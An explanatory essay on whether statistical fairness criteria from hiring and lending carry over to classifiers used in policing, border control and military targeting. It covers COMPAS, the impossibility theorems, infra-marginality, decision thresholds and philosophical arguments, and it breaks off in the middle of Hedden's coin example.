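# Do civilian fairness criteria apply to AI used in policing, border control and war?

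## What do the fairness criteria measure, and which state powers are at issue?

Fairness criteria are statistical tests that compare how a classifier performs for different groups of people, such as men and women, or black and white defendants. A classifier is a procedure that uses data about a person or an object to assign them to a category, such as likely to repay a loan or not, or on a watchlist or not. Psychologists developed most of the tests in the 1960s and 1970s for hiring and university admission, and computer scientists revived them in the 2010s for credit and court risk scores. States also use classifiers to decide where to use force. Police compare faces in a crowd with lists of wanted people, border agencies score travellers, and armed forces have software that nominates targets.

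### Four outcomes, five measures

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, group A, 200 have the property that a system is designed to detect, such as being on a watchlist or carrying a knife in a bag. The system flags (marks for action) 320 people, half of them correctly. Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether they have the property and whether the system flags them.

| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
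|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 160 true positives | 40 false negatives | 200 |
| Lacks the property | 160 false positives | 640 true negatives | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) draws the same table for people on parole. A "positive" there is a parolee who fails, so the word does not imply a good outcome.

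The *base rate* is the share of the group that truly has the property, here 20%. The *flag rate* is the share that the system flags, here 32%. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with the property whom the system flags. In the top row that is 160 of 200, or 80%, and the system misses the other 40. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the property whom the system flags, which in the row below is 160 of 800, or 20%. *Precision*, also known as positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the property, which in the first column is 160 of 320, or 50%.

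The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 160 mistakes. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains that they have different denominators. A member of group A who lacks the property has a 20% risk of being flagged, which is the false positive rate. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right, which is the precision, and here half of the alerts are right. Berk and colleagues use the term "use error" for the share of wrong predictions among those made, since an official in the field has the prediction but does not yet know the outcome.

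### Comparing two groups

Group B also has 1,000 members, but only 100 of them have the property. The system flags 80 of those 100 and 80 of the other 900.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| Flag rate | 32% | 16% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.9% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |

*Flag-rate parity*, which computer scientists call demographic or statistical parity, requires the system to flag equal shares of each group. The system here fails because it flags one group at twice the rate of the other. *Error-rate parity*, or equalized odds, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The system fails this too, because its false positive rates are far apart, although its true positive rates match. It would pass equal opportunity, a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates, and it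 would also pass a test of equal precision.

*Calibration* requires that people with the same risk score have the property equally often, whatever their group. It applies to scores, so the four cells alone cannot show whether it holds. Suppose that the system gives everyone a score of 0%, 10% or 50%. In group A, 280 people score 0% and none has the property, 400 score 10% and 40 have it, and 320 score 50% and 160 have it. In group B, 640 people score 0% and none has the property, 200 score 10% and 20 have it, and 160 score 50% and 80 have it. At each score, the share of people with the property equals the score in both groups, so calibration holds. Any *threshold* (the score above which the system flags a person) between 10% and 50% produces exactly the counts in the table above. If the system instead output only "flag" or "no flag", calibration would fail among the people it does not flag,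 because 5.9% of them have the property in group A and 2.4% in group B.

So the same system is fair by calibration and equal precision but unfair by flag-rate parity and error-rate parity. Improving the system without making it perfect would not remove this conflict, because it follows from the arithmetic whenever base rates differ.

Another rule, which Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call *anti-classification* in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, requires that a decision take no account of race, sex or any other protected trait, so that two people who differ only in that trait get the same result. Because the rule concerns inputs, a table of outcomes cannot show whether a system obeys it.

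### Hiring, testing and credit

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted the search for such measures. Title VII forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court applied it to a company that promoted only people with a high school diploma. The rule kept most black employees out and had little to do with the work. The Court held it illegal regardless of the company's intent. This doctrine is now known as disparate impact. Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that it forbids only unjustified disparities, so the rule would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the job.

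Under the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. This is a loose form of flag-rate parity. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer can also defend a selection test by showing that it is valid for the job.

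The four-fifths rule treats selection as the favourable outcome, so it can pass systems with large disparities when people do not want to be selected. In the two-group example, group A is flagged at twice the rate of group B. The favourable outcome is now to be left alone, which happens to 68% of group A and 84% of group B. The ratio is 81%, so the system passes. Passing becomes easier as flags become rarer. If a system flags 2% of one group and 0.1% of another, a twentyfold difference, the ratio between the shares left alone is 98%.

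The rule is now being challenged even in hiring. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded in a June 9 opinion that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). A separate National Law Review article on the Commission's agenda gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action on rescinding the guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027.

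The other criteria are older than most people in machine learning suppose. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to educational and employment testing between 1966 and 1976. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, held a test to be biased if its predictions for some group were consistently too high or too low, which is close kin to a failure of calibration. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973. Robert Linn described equal precision in the same year without recommending it, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick considered the pair of conditions that now goes by the name of equalized odds. Robert Thorndike had a measure of his own that has mostly dropped out of use: the number of people selected, divided by the number who truly qualify, should be the same in each group. (The two-group example passes, with 1.6 flags per person sought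 on both sides.)

These writers also disagreed about what can be fair. Cleary thought it was the test itself. Thorndike, Linn and Cole thought it was a particular use of the test, which means that even if software has been fair in one use, we can conclude little about whether the same software would be fair in another. The research nearly stopped after 1976, with no agreed criterion. In 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing".

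The criteria entered computer science through lending. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to calculate how much profit a profit-maximizing lender would keep under each criterion. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal true positive rates, 80.2% for equalized odds and 69.8% for demographic parity. The paper therefore measured the cost of fairness in lost profit, which has no obvious counterpart in policing.

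### The COMPAS dispute

The fairness criteria became famous through a dispute over the use of COMPAS in jail decisions. Courts in several parts of the United States use this commercial risk score, which runs from 1 to 10, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called it biased against black people and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted defendants as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years. They treated scores of 5 and above as a prediction of higher risk.

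Among black defendants without a new arrest, 805 of 1,795 had such a score, a false positive rate of 44.9%. Among white defendants, it was 349 of 1,488, or 23.5%. White reoffenders were more likely to have low scores, at 48% compared with 28% of black reoffenders. The makers of COMPAS replied that their scores were calibrated. In Long's example, this means that black and white defendants with a score of 8 are equally likely to face a new arrest. ProPublica's own tables partly support the makers, since precision was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

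Both sides' numbers were roughly correct. The base rates of rearrest were 51% and 39%, and, as in the two-group example, precision was similar but the false positive rate was about twice as high in one group. Some of the details depend on ProPublica's choices. COMPAS itself has no two-way split at 5, as Long notes, and when the reporters raised the threshold to 8, the disparity grew to three to one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that the two-year files contained too many reoffenders. That mistake inflates the base rates and precision but doesn't affect the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people without a new arrest.

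Broward County used the COMPAS score mainly to decide whom to release and whom to hold before trial. The "civilian" criteria originated in hiring, testing and credit, but their best-known application was already in pretrial detention. The ten years of argument about COMPAS count against the view that the criteria don't apply to state force. The argument also suggests that applying them there is difficult, because the two sides agreed on most of the figures but not on which of them measured fairness.

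### What makes a state function coercive

A *coercive state function* is a task in which the state imposes a burden by force or the threat of it. The three at issue here are policing, border control and military targeting. Lending to students and hiring clerks are not coercive functions, though the state may well use a classifier for them.

Corbett-Davies and Goel define a decision rule as a choice between two actions, such as granting or denying a loan, or releasing or detaining a defendant. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the circumstances of state decisions differ from those of a loan decision in five ways that matter for the criteria.

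The clearest difference between civilian and state uses of AI is consent. A loan applicant chooses to apply, and can try another bank or do without. People who walk past a police camera have not applied for anything, and a family living near a front line often has nowhere else to go. Border control falls in between, because a visa applicant does choose to apply, but only the destination state can grant entry.

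Who gains from a flag also matters. A bank that turns away a good borrower loses the interest, so it has a financial reason to avoid false positives. A police force that stops the wrong person loses a few minutes of an officer's time, while most of the harm falls on the person stopped and any gain in safety goes to the public. Long shows how much this matters with a variation on COMPAS in which the authorities give money to everyone at high risk of rearrest. Every rate in the table stays the same, but people wrongly flagged as high risk now benefit.

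The people sought may also be very rare. ProPublica counted 3,251 reoffenders among 7,214 defendants, close to half. Suppose instead that a crowd of a million contains 100 wanted people, and that a camera system flags 80 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else. It produces about 1,000 false alerts and 80 true ones, a precision of 7%, even though its error rates would be excellent for a system used in a bank. Rarity also makes groups hard to compare. If a minority makes up 5% of the wanted people, its true positive rate is based on only five people.

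Both civilian and state data lack outcomes for some people. A bank learns of a default from missed payments, whoever the borrower is, but it can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Courts can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if free. Police records have a further defect because the police help to create them. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that black and white Americans who commit the same offence are arrested at different rates, especially for minor crimes such as drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk for minorities. When the label is wrong in this way, people are counted in the wrong cells of the table, which distorts every rate computed from it.

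Finally, errors differ in whether they can be undone. A bank can reconsider a refused loan a month later. A court can pay compensation for a week in jail but cannot give the week back, and a mistaken attack often leaves nobody to compensate. All these differences are matters of degree, and the state's decision is not always the more harmful one. A refused mortgage, for example, can do more lasting harm than a ten-minute border check. But a targeting decision is extreme in nearly all of these respects.

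### When does a criterion carry over?

To ask whether a criterion carries over from lending to, say, a checkpoint is to ask three things that people tend to run together.

The fairness criteria differ considerably in the data needed to compute them. Flag-rate parity requires only a count of flags by group. Precision requires knowing whether the flags were correct, which a search usually reveals. False positive and true positive rates also require the true status of people nobody stopped, and calibration requires it for people across the whole range of scores. Broward County could supply this information because most of its defendants were released and left a court record, but there is no such record for a crowd.

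A fairness measure can be easy to obtain without tracking anything that matters morally. ProPublica took unequal false positive rates as its main evidence of bias, but Long argues that they do not measure fairness at all. A measure's meaning can also change with the setting. The four-fifths rule, for example, counts opportunities in hiring but would count burdens at a roadblock.

In the United States, disparate impact rules come largely from statutes on matters such as employment and housing. The Constitution's equal protection clause, which binds government agents, forbids acting with a "discriminatory purpose", a point for which Corbett-Davies and Goel cite *Washington v. Davis* (1976). The clause therefore does not require flag-rate parity at an American checkpoint. Such parity is simple to compute, but it is open to dispute wherever base rates truly differ.

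## Why can the criteria not all be met at once?

The system in the two-group example had the same precision and true positive rate for both groups, but its false positive rates were 20% and 8.9%. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper on the COMPAS dispute, Chouldechova showed why with a single equation.

### One equation ties the rates together

Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then p × N people have the property, and the system flags a share TPR of them. The other (1 − p) × N people lack it, and the system flags a share FPR of them. So

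true positives = TPR × p × N

false positives = FPR × (1 − p) × N

For each right flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. At a precision of 50% that is one wrong flag per right flag, and at 10% it is nine. Dividing the false positives by the true positives must give the same ratio, and N cancels:

[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − precision) / precision

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's equation:

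FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

For group A, p / (1 − p) is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Precision is 50%, so the middle term is 1, and the true positive rate is 0.8. Multiplying the three gives a false positive rate of 20%. For group B, only the base rate changes, so p / (1 − p) is 0.111 and the false positive rate is 8.9%.

To give both groups the same false positive rate, the designer has to give up something else. The system could wrongly flag 180 members of group B instead of 80, which raises B's false positive rate to 20% and cuts the precision of flags in B to 31%. Or it could flag far fewer members of group A, 71 rightly and 71 wrongly. Precision stays at 50%, but the system misses 129 of the 200 people it is meant to find in group A, up from 40.

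The equation also separates the factors behind the COMPAS disparity. ProPublica found that the false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Rearrest rates of 51% and 39% make the term p / (1 − p) 1.6 times as large for black defendants. Their higher true positive rate, 72% against 52%, would raise the ratio from 1.6 to 2.2, but their slightly higher precision lowers it to 1.9. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted at higher cut-offs.

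Base rates don't determine the size of the gap, though. Berk and colleagues built a forecast of arrest for violent crime from the records of 13,396 black and 6,604 white people at arraignment (the first court appearance). They tuned it so that a forecast of no violence was right about equally often for both groups (93% and 94%). The false positive rate was 24% for black defendants and 2% for white defendants. The base rates of violent arrest were 11% and 6%, and that difference explains only a factor of about two in the twelvefold gap. The rest comes largely from the tuning, since the model correctly flagged 51% of the black defendants who were later arrested for a violent crime but only 7% of the white ones.

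### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- Within each group, a score of 30% means that 30% of the people who receive it have the property, and likewise for every other score.
- People who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
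- People who lack the property receive the same average score in both groups.

The conditions on averages extend error-rate parity from flags to scores. The theorem is that no scoring method can satisfy all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. If scores are calibrated in this way, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the property, because 100 people with a score of 10% contribute 10 to the total and include 10 such people. Let x be the average score of people who lack the property and y the average score of people who have it. Then, per head,

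(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, but the right side differs whenever base rates differ. The one way out is y = 1, where the division is not allowed. Then x must be 0, so everybody with the property scores 100% and everybody else scores zero.

In the two-group example, people with the property have an average score of 42% in both groups. People without it average 14.5% in group A and 6.4% in group B. Innocent people in group A therefore face, on average, more than twice as much suspicion as innocent people in group B, although every score is accurate.

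Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about how the scores arise, so the result covers an official's hunches as well as software. They also prove that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites the general finding that any two of flag-rate parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ. A group's calibrated scores average out to its base rate, so groups with different base rates have different average scores. If instead the error rates are equal, the flag rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), which also changes with the base rate p unless the system flags the guilty and the innocent equally often.

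Greater accuracy does reduce the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) adds up a score's miscalibration between groups and its imbalances in average score, weighting each by how many people it affects. For scores that are calibrated over the whole population, the paper proves that this total equals the mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how much the groups' shares differ between people with and without the property. In the two-group example, the mean squared error is 0.087. Group A makes up 67% of the people with the property and 47% of those without it, a difference of 0.196, so the total is 0.017. All of it comes from the imbalance in average score among people who lack the property, because the other conditions hold. Halving the error would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from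 one criterion to another.

All these results treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead assume that people consider the penalty when deciding whether to break a rule. In their model, an institution can equalize error rates by randomly changing some of the flags, and set penalties so that both groups offend equally often. This makes the criteria compatible, but the institution may have to punish members of different groups differently for the same flag. Tax authorities and courts that scale fines to income already do something similar. A police force that scaled penalties to ethnicity would replace a statistical inequality with openly unequal punishment. Changing penalties also wouldn't change who is already on a watchlist.

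The theorems do not establish which criterion to drop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches the criterion to the decision: equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. This is a reasonable starting point, but equal false positive rates are a poor guide to how officials treat people.

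### One threshold, two spreads of risk

Even with equal base rates, a single rule can produce unequal errors. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) imagine that some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 1% chance, while for black drivers the chances are 50% and 1%. Officers can tell the types apart, and they search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Their hit rate is 75% for white drivers and 50% for black drivers. Someone who saw only the hit rates might conclude that officers search black drivers on weaker grounds than white drivers, but the threshold is the same for both.

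Suppose also that 98 of every 1,000 white drivers and 148 of every 1,000 black drivers are of the riskier type, which makes the base rates equal.

| Per 1,000 drivers | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 8.25% | 8.25% |
| Searched | 98 | 148 |
| True positive rate | 89% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 75% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 2.7% | 8.1% |

An innocent black driver is three times as likely to be searched as an innocent white driver, even though the decision is unbiased and the base rates are equal. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the criteria, but they don't guarantee it. Long writes that a calibrated score with one threshold gives the higher false positive rate to the group with the higher base rate. This is usually true, but not always. If 100 white drivers per 1,000 were of the riskier type instead of 98, white drivers would have the higher base rate but still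 only a third of black drivers' false positive rate.

Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. Whether officers hold everyone to the same standard depends on how they treat drivers at the margin, whose risk is right at the threshold for a search. Hit rates and error rates are averages over all drivers, including many far from that threshold. In another hypothetical case from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of "red" drivers and find contraband on 39% of those searched, compared with 64% and 44% for "blue" drivers. These figures are consistent with thresholds of 30% for red and 35% for blue, which would discriminate against red drivers. They are equally consistent with 30% for red and 25% for blue, which would discriminate against blue drivers, so a hit-rate test can misidentify which group is being discriminated against.

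Equalizing false positive rates usually means giving up the common threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that if a 25% risk of violent rearrest were the right threshold for detention in Broward County, the best way to equalize the rates would be to detain white defendants from a risk of 17% and black defendants from 31%. (Their text reverses these two figures, but their conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter rule requires this order.) They also found a worse method, which keeps the common threshold but equalizes the rates only once black defendants' scores have been blurred until they are barely better than random.

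This is a strong argument against inferring bias from unequal error rates, but it doesn't show that the unequal errors are harmless or that nobody is responsible for them. The spread of risk can differ between groups because, as Simoiu and colleagues mention, innocent members of a minority may expect discrimination and so appear as nervous as the guilty. A classifier can also have worse data on one group, so that the same threshold is applied to weaker evidence for that group.

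### When almost nobody has the property

In the examples so far, many people in each group had the property. Suppose instead that a camera system scans a million people from each of two groups, C and D. A watchlist includes 1 in 100,000 people in C and 1 in 50,000 in D. The system has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% for both groups.

| Per million people scanned | Group C | Group D |
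|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 10 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 9 | 18 |
| False alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flag rate | 0.101% | 0.102% |
| Precision | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Error-rate parity holds exactly, and flag-rate parity almost does. The flag rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so when p is this small, it is almost equal to the false positive rate. The two criteria conflicted in the first example, but here they nearly coincide. An auditor can therefore compare false positive rates by counting alerts and passers-by in each group. If the system flags one group at three times the rate of another, its false positive rate for that group is about three times as high.

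The shortcut works only while false alerts far outnumber correct ones. If the system wrongly flagged one person in a million, it would produce about 10 alerts in group C and 19 in group D, and the flag rates would follow the base rates instead.

Precision is roughly p × TPR / FPR, so it doubles when the base rate p doubles. The operator could satisfy the criterion of equal precision either by halving the false alerts in group C, which would be welcome, or by doubling them in group D, which would wrongly flag another thousand people.

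False positive rates can also mislead because they depend on which harmless people are counted. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start charging people, mostly black, with minor drug offences, and that courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. The false positive rate for black defendants falls because more of the people counted are harmless and released, although the policy has arguably hurt black people. A camera operator could likewise lower the rate by scanning more people who look like nobody on the watchlist.

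### What a mistake costs

A precision of 0.9% may or may not be enough to act on, depending on the action. Let r be the probability that a person has the property. Call the cost of acting against someone who lacks it C<sub>FP</sub>, and the cost of leaving alone someone who has it C<sub>FN</sub>. The expected cost of acting is (1 − r) × C<sub>FP</sub>, and the expected cost of not acting is r × C<sub>FN</sub>. Acting is the better choice when

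r × C<sub>FN</sub> > (1 − r) × C<sub>FP</sub>

or, solving for r, when

r > C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>)

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That makes a wrongful conviction more than ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the threshold is above 10/11, or about 91%. By contrast, in estimates for criminal risk assessment that Chouldechova cites, a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Ratios of 2.6 and 15 give thresholds of about 28% and 6%.

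The simple formula leaves out the burden on people who do have the property. The fuller version by Corbett-Davies and Goel treats the burden of detention as the same whether or not the detainee would have offended, and the threshold is that burden divided by the value of preventing the crime. A threshold of 25% then means that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime.

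Hardly anyone had tried to measure these costs for detention. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson asked what statistical risk of future crime, if any, justifies detaining someone briefly. Stevenson and Mayson then ran a survey, summarized in The Appeal's *virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*, that asked people to weigh jail against crime as if they could suffer either themselves. Respondents rated even short detention as so harmful that, as Stevenson and Mayson (2022) conclude in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. The result depends on counting the detainee's suffering in full, and a legislature that thinks mainly of victims will set a lower threshold. More fundamentally, Long questions whether a violation of someone's rights belongs in a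 sum of costs at all.

### What calibration can and cannot do

Anyone who applies such a threshold needs scores that are true probabilities. Long supposes that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for black defendants, and that judges, unaware of this, detain everyone who scores 8 or more. A black defendant who scores 8 then has a 40% chance of being jailed even though he would not have been rearrested, compared with 20% for a white defendant, so the judges are in effect applying a lower threshold to black people.

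Corbett-Davies and Goel report a similar pattern in real COMPAS scores from Broward County, where fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. The direct remedy is to take sex into account, which violates anti-classification.

A score that means the same thing for every group is still not enough. A score that ranked people backwards, with the safest at the top, would pass the test if it did so in the same way for every group. To compare a score with 10/11, an official also needs the score to be an accurate probability, so that about 91% of people scored at 91% have the predicted outcome.

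Calibration does not prevent discrimination either. Suppose the police in the contraband example could no longer tell which black drivers were more likely to carry contraband, and gave every black driver the group's average score of 8.25%. The scores would still be calibrated. Officers would search no black drivers at a threshold of 10%, but at 5% they would search all 1,000, compared with 98 white drivers. Banks once did something similar by judging applicants only on their neighbourhood, a practice known as redlining.

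Calibration also doesn't determine where to set the threshold. An agency that acts at 6% and one that waits for 91% can use the same calibrated scores. The choice between these thresholds depends entirely on how much harm the mistakes would do.

### Is a probability evidence about a person?

Legal standards of proof look like a series of such thresholds. In the United States, police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to arrest them, and a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The worse a mistake would be, the more certainty the law requires. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, meaning more than 50%, which is the right threshold if both errors are equally bad. The criminal standard fits Blackstone's ratio fairly well, but the lower standards are harder to express as numbers. The US Supreme Court held in *Maryland v. Pringle*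 (2003) that probable cause cannot be turned into a percentage, and the law of war's rule of doubt has no figure either.

Many philosophers and lawyers think the problem is more than vagueness. Suppose 100 people were in a warehouse, 95 of them joined in an attack on a guard, and no record shows which 95. Each person is 95% likely to be guilty, which is above Blackstone's threshold, yet few people would convict someone picked at random. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the classic analysis in 1986, as Long notes. She held that individualized evidence must be causally connected to the fact at issue, as a witness's report is when the witness saw the blow. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed the related test of whether we would still have the evidence if the person were innocent. In the warehouse we would, because the 95% figure is the same for everyone there.

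Defenders of statistics reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. We trust a witness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, and a court that prefers a shaky witness to a reliable statistic will make more mistakes. This is a good argument, but it doesn't explain why the warehouse case seems so wrong.

Some classifiers produce individualized evidence and others do not. A face recognition alert is individualized to a considerable degree, because the system in the watchlist example would not have flagged 999 of every 1,000 people who are not on the list. Yet only 0.9% of its alerts are correct. A risk score based on age and district may give a much higher probability, even though it rests on nothing the person did. It is hard to see how either could justify an arrest by itself.

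At those precisions, acting on an alert in group C is worthwhile only if missing a suspect is more than 111 times as bad as a wrongful intervention. In group D, the threshold is 56 times. If the true ratio is 80, officers following the cost rule would act on alerts for people in D and ignore identical alerts for people in C, even when the people differ only in the group they belong to.

How much this matters depends on the burden on the people stopped. American law requires an officer to have a specific reason to suspect someone before stopping them on the street, but in *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990) the Supreme Court allowed police to stop every driver at a sobriety checkpoint. Police had stopped 126 cars there and made two arrests, a hit rate of 1.6%, which is about the same as the camera's. But the average driver was delayed only about 25 seconds, and the police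 had not singled anyone out.

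## Is it unfair if wrongful stops, detentions or attacks fall unequally?

Every driver at the Michigan checkpoint bore the same small delay, but most coercive systems burden some groups more than others. Philosophers disagree about whether the inequality wrongs innocent people in the more burdened group, beyond the mistake itself. Civilian fairness criteria don't settle this, partly because they come from settings such as lending, where the person selected usually benefits.

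### Who gains from a correct flag?

In the lending column below, a flag is an approved loan and the property sought is the ability to repay.

| Outcome | Loan approval | Police search for knives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | Borrower and bank both gain | Carrier loses liberty, possible victims gain |
| Wrong flag | Borrower takes on an unpayable debt, bank loses money | Innocent person undergoes a search, nobody gains |
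| Missed case | Good borrower goes without, bank loses interest | Carrier goes free, possible victims stay at risk |

People who would repay arguably have a claim to a loan, and equal true positive rates mean that this claim is met equally often in each group. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, show that every standard criterion assumes how good or bad each outcome is for the person and which people have equal claims to a good outcome. Knife carriers, however, have no claim to a search and do not want one, so a true positive rate of zero would suit them best. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen points out in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* that, for an offender, a false positive is bad and a false negative is good.

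Equal true positive rates might still protect offenders from selective enforcement. If police catch 80% of people carrying something illegal in one group and 40% in another, a guilty member of the first group can object that the state lets others off for the same act. But police could fully answer this objection by catching more offenders in the second group, which would not help the person who objected.

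Victims are the more plausible beneficiaries of equal true positive rates. Suppose a system finds 90% of violent offenders in group A and 60% in group B, and 80% of victims in each group have an attacker from their own group. The system finds the attackers of 84% of victims in A and 66% of victims in B, so B gets worse protection. If only half of the victims have an attacker from their own group, the figure is 75% for both groups. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) cites US survey data in which 51% of violent victimizations from 2012 to 2015 involved people of the same race. An agency that cares about equal protection should therefore count victims by group, since offenders' true positive rates can be misleading. At an airport, where a bomb threatens everyone on the plane, equal true positive rates protect no group in particular.

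False positives are simpler. An innocent person gains nothing from being searched, detained or attacked, whichever group they belong to, so most of the philosophical argument has been about false positives.

### Would an innocent person be better off in the other group?

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair, and he builds the argument from three premises:

- A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to wish that they belonged to another group.
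- People who have no such reason have no complaint of procedural unfairness based on that rate.
- If nobody in the group has such a complaint, the unequal rates do not make the procedure unfair to the group.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about wishing, which Long supports with an example about grading. A course has two sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, one in five of the Bs the grader gives is a mistake. Section 1 gets 10 Bs, of which 2 are wrong, and Section 2 gets 20 Bs, of which 4 are wrong. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in Section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in Section 2. Filbert, one of the four students wrongly given a B in Section 2, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that a B has the same 20% chance of being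 wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other one.

Equal rates do not guarantee fairness either. The grader could equalize the rates at 40% by marking down six more A papers in Section 1, but this would treat Section 1 more harshly and help nobody in Section 2. Long suspects that people find the criterion attractive because they confuse it with a lottery. If a trip has places for 120 of 150 people, and the organizers know that all of them are equally suitable, everyone should face the same 20% chance of exclusion. Police and judges cannot hold such a lottery among the innocent because they do not know who is innocent.

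In the grading story, the grader catches 80% of the true B papers in both sections, yet marks down A papers four times as often in Section 2. The A papers there must look more like B papers, unless the grader is taking the section into account. The claim that Filbert has no reason to prefer Section 1 assumes that his paper would look the same there. That assumption is natural for an essay but much less so for a police record. If police arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct, an innocent black man with three old arrests might well have had only one if he had been white, so he has a reason to wish he belonged to the other group.

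Long can accept most of this while denying that the gap in false positive rates measures the unfairness. He grants that the link between arrests and crime is probably biased, and that unequal false positive rates are often a symptom of unfairness elsewhere. He also grants that unequal rates can themselves do harm. When the state wrongly detains a large share of a community's innocent members, each further detention may do more damage, which would justify a higher threshold for that community.

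On Long's account, two innocent people from different groups who are jailed because an accurate score put their risk at 80% can each complain of the mistake, but neither can complain of discrimination. The same would be true if the state had killed both in an air strike at 80%, although far more people would reject that threshold for killing. Long leaves open how a theory should weigh the violation of someone's rights against the risk of inaction. Whatever the answer, his account condemns an army that attacks at 60% certainty in one ethnic group's villages but waits for 90% in another's, because it values the first group's lives less, even if the false positive rates match.

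### Coins that fail nearly every test

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further. He imagines that each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor forecasts heads if the labelled chance is above 50%. In room A, 12 people have 75% coins and 8 have 12.5% coins. In room B, 10 have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are as follows.

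| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Flag rate | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

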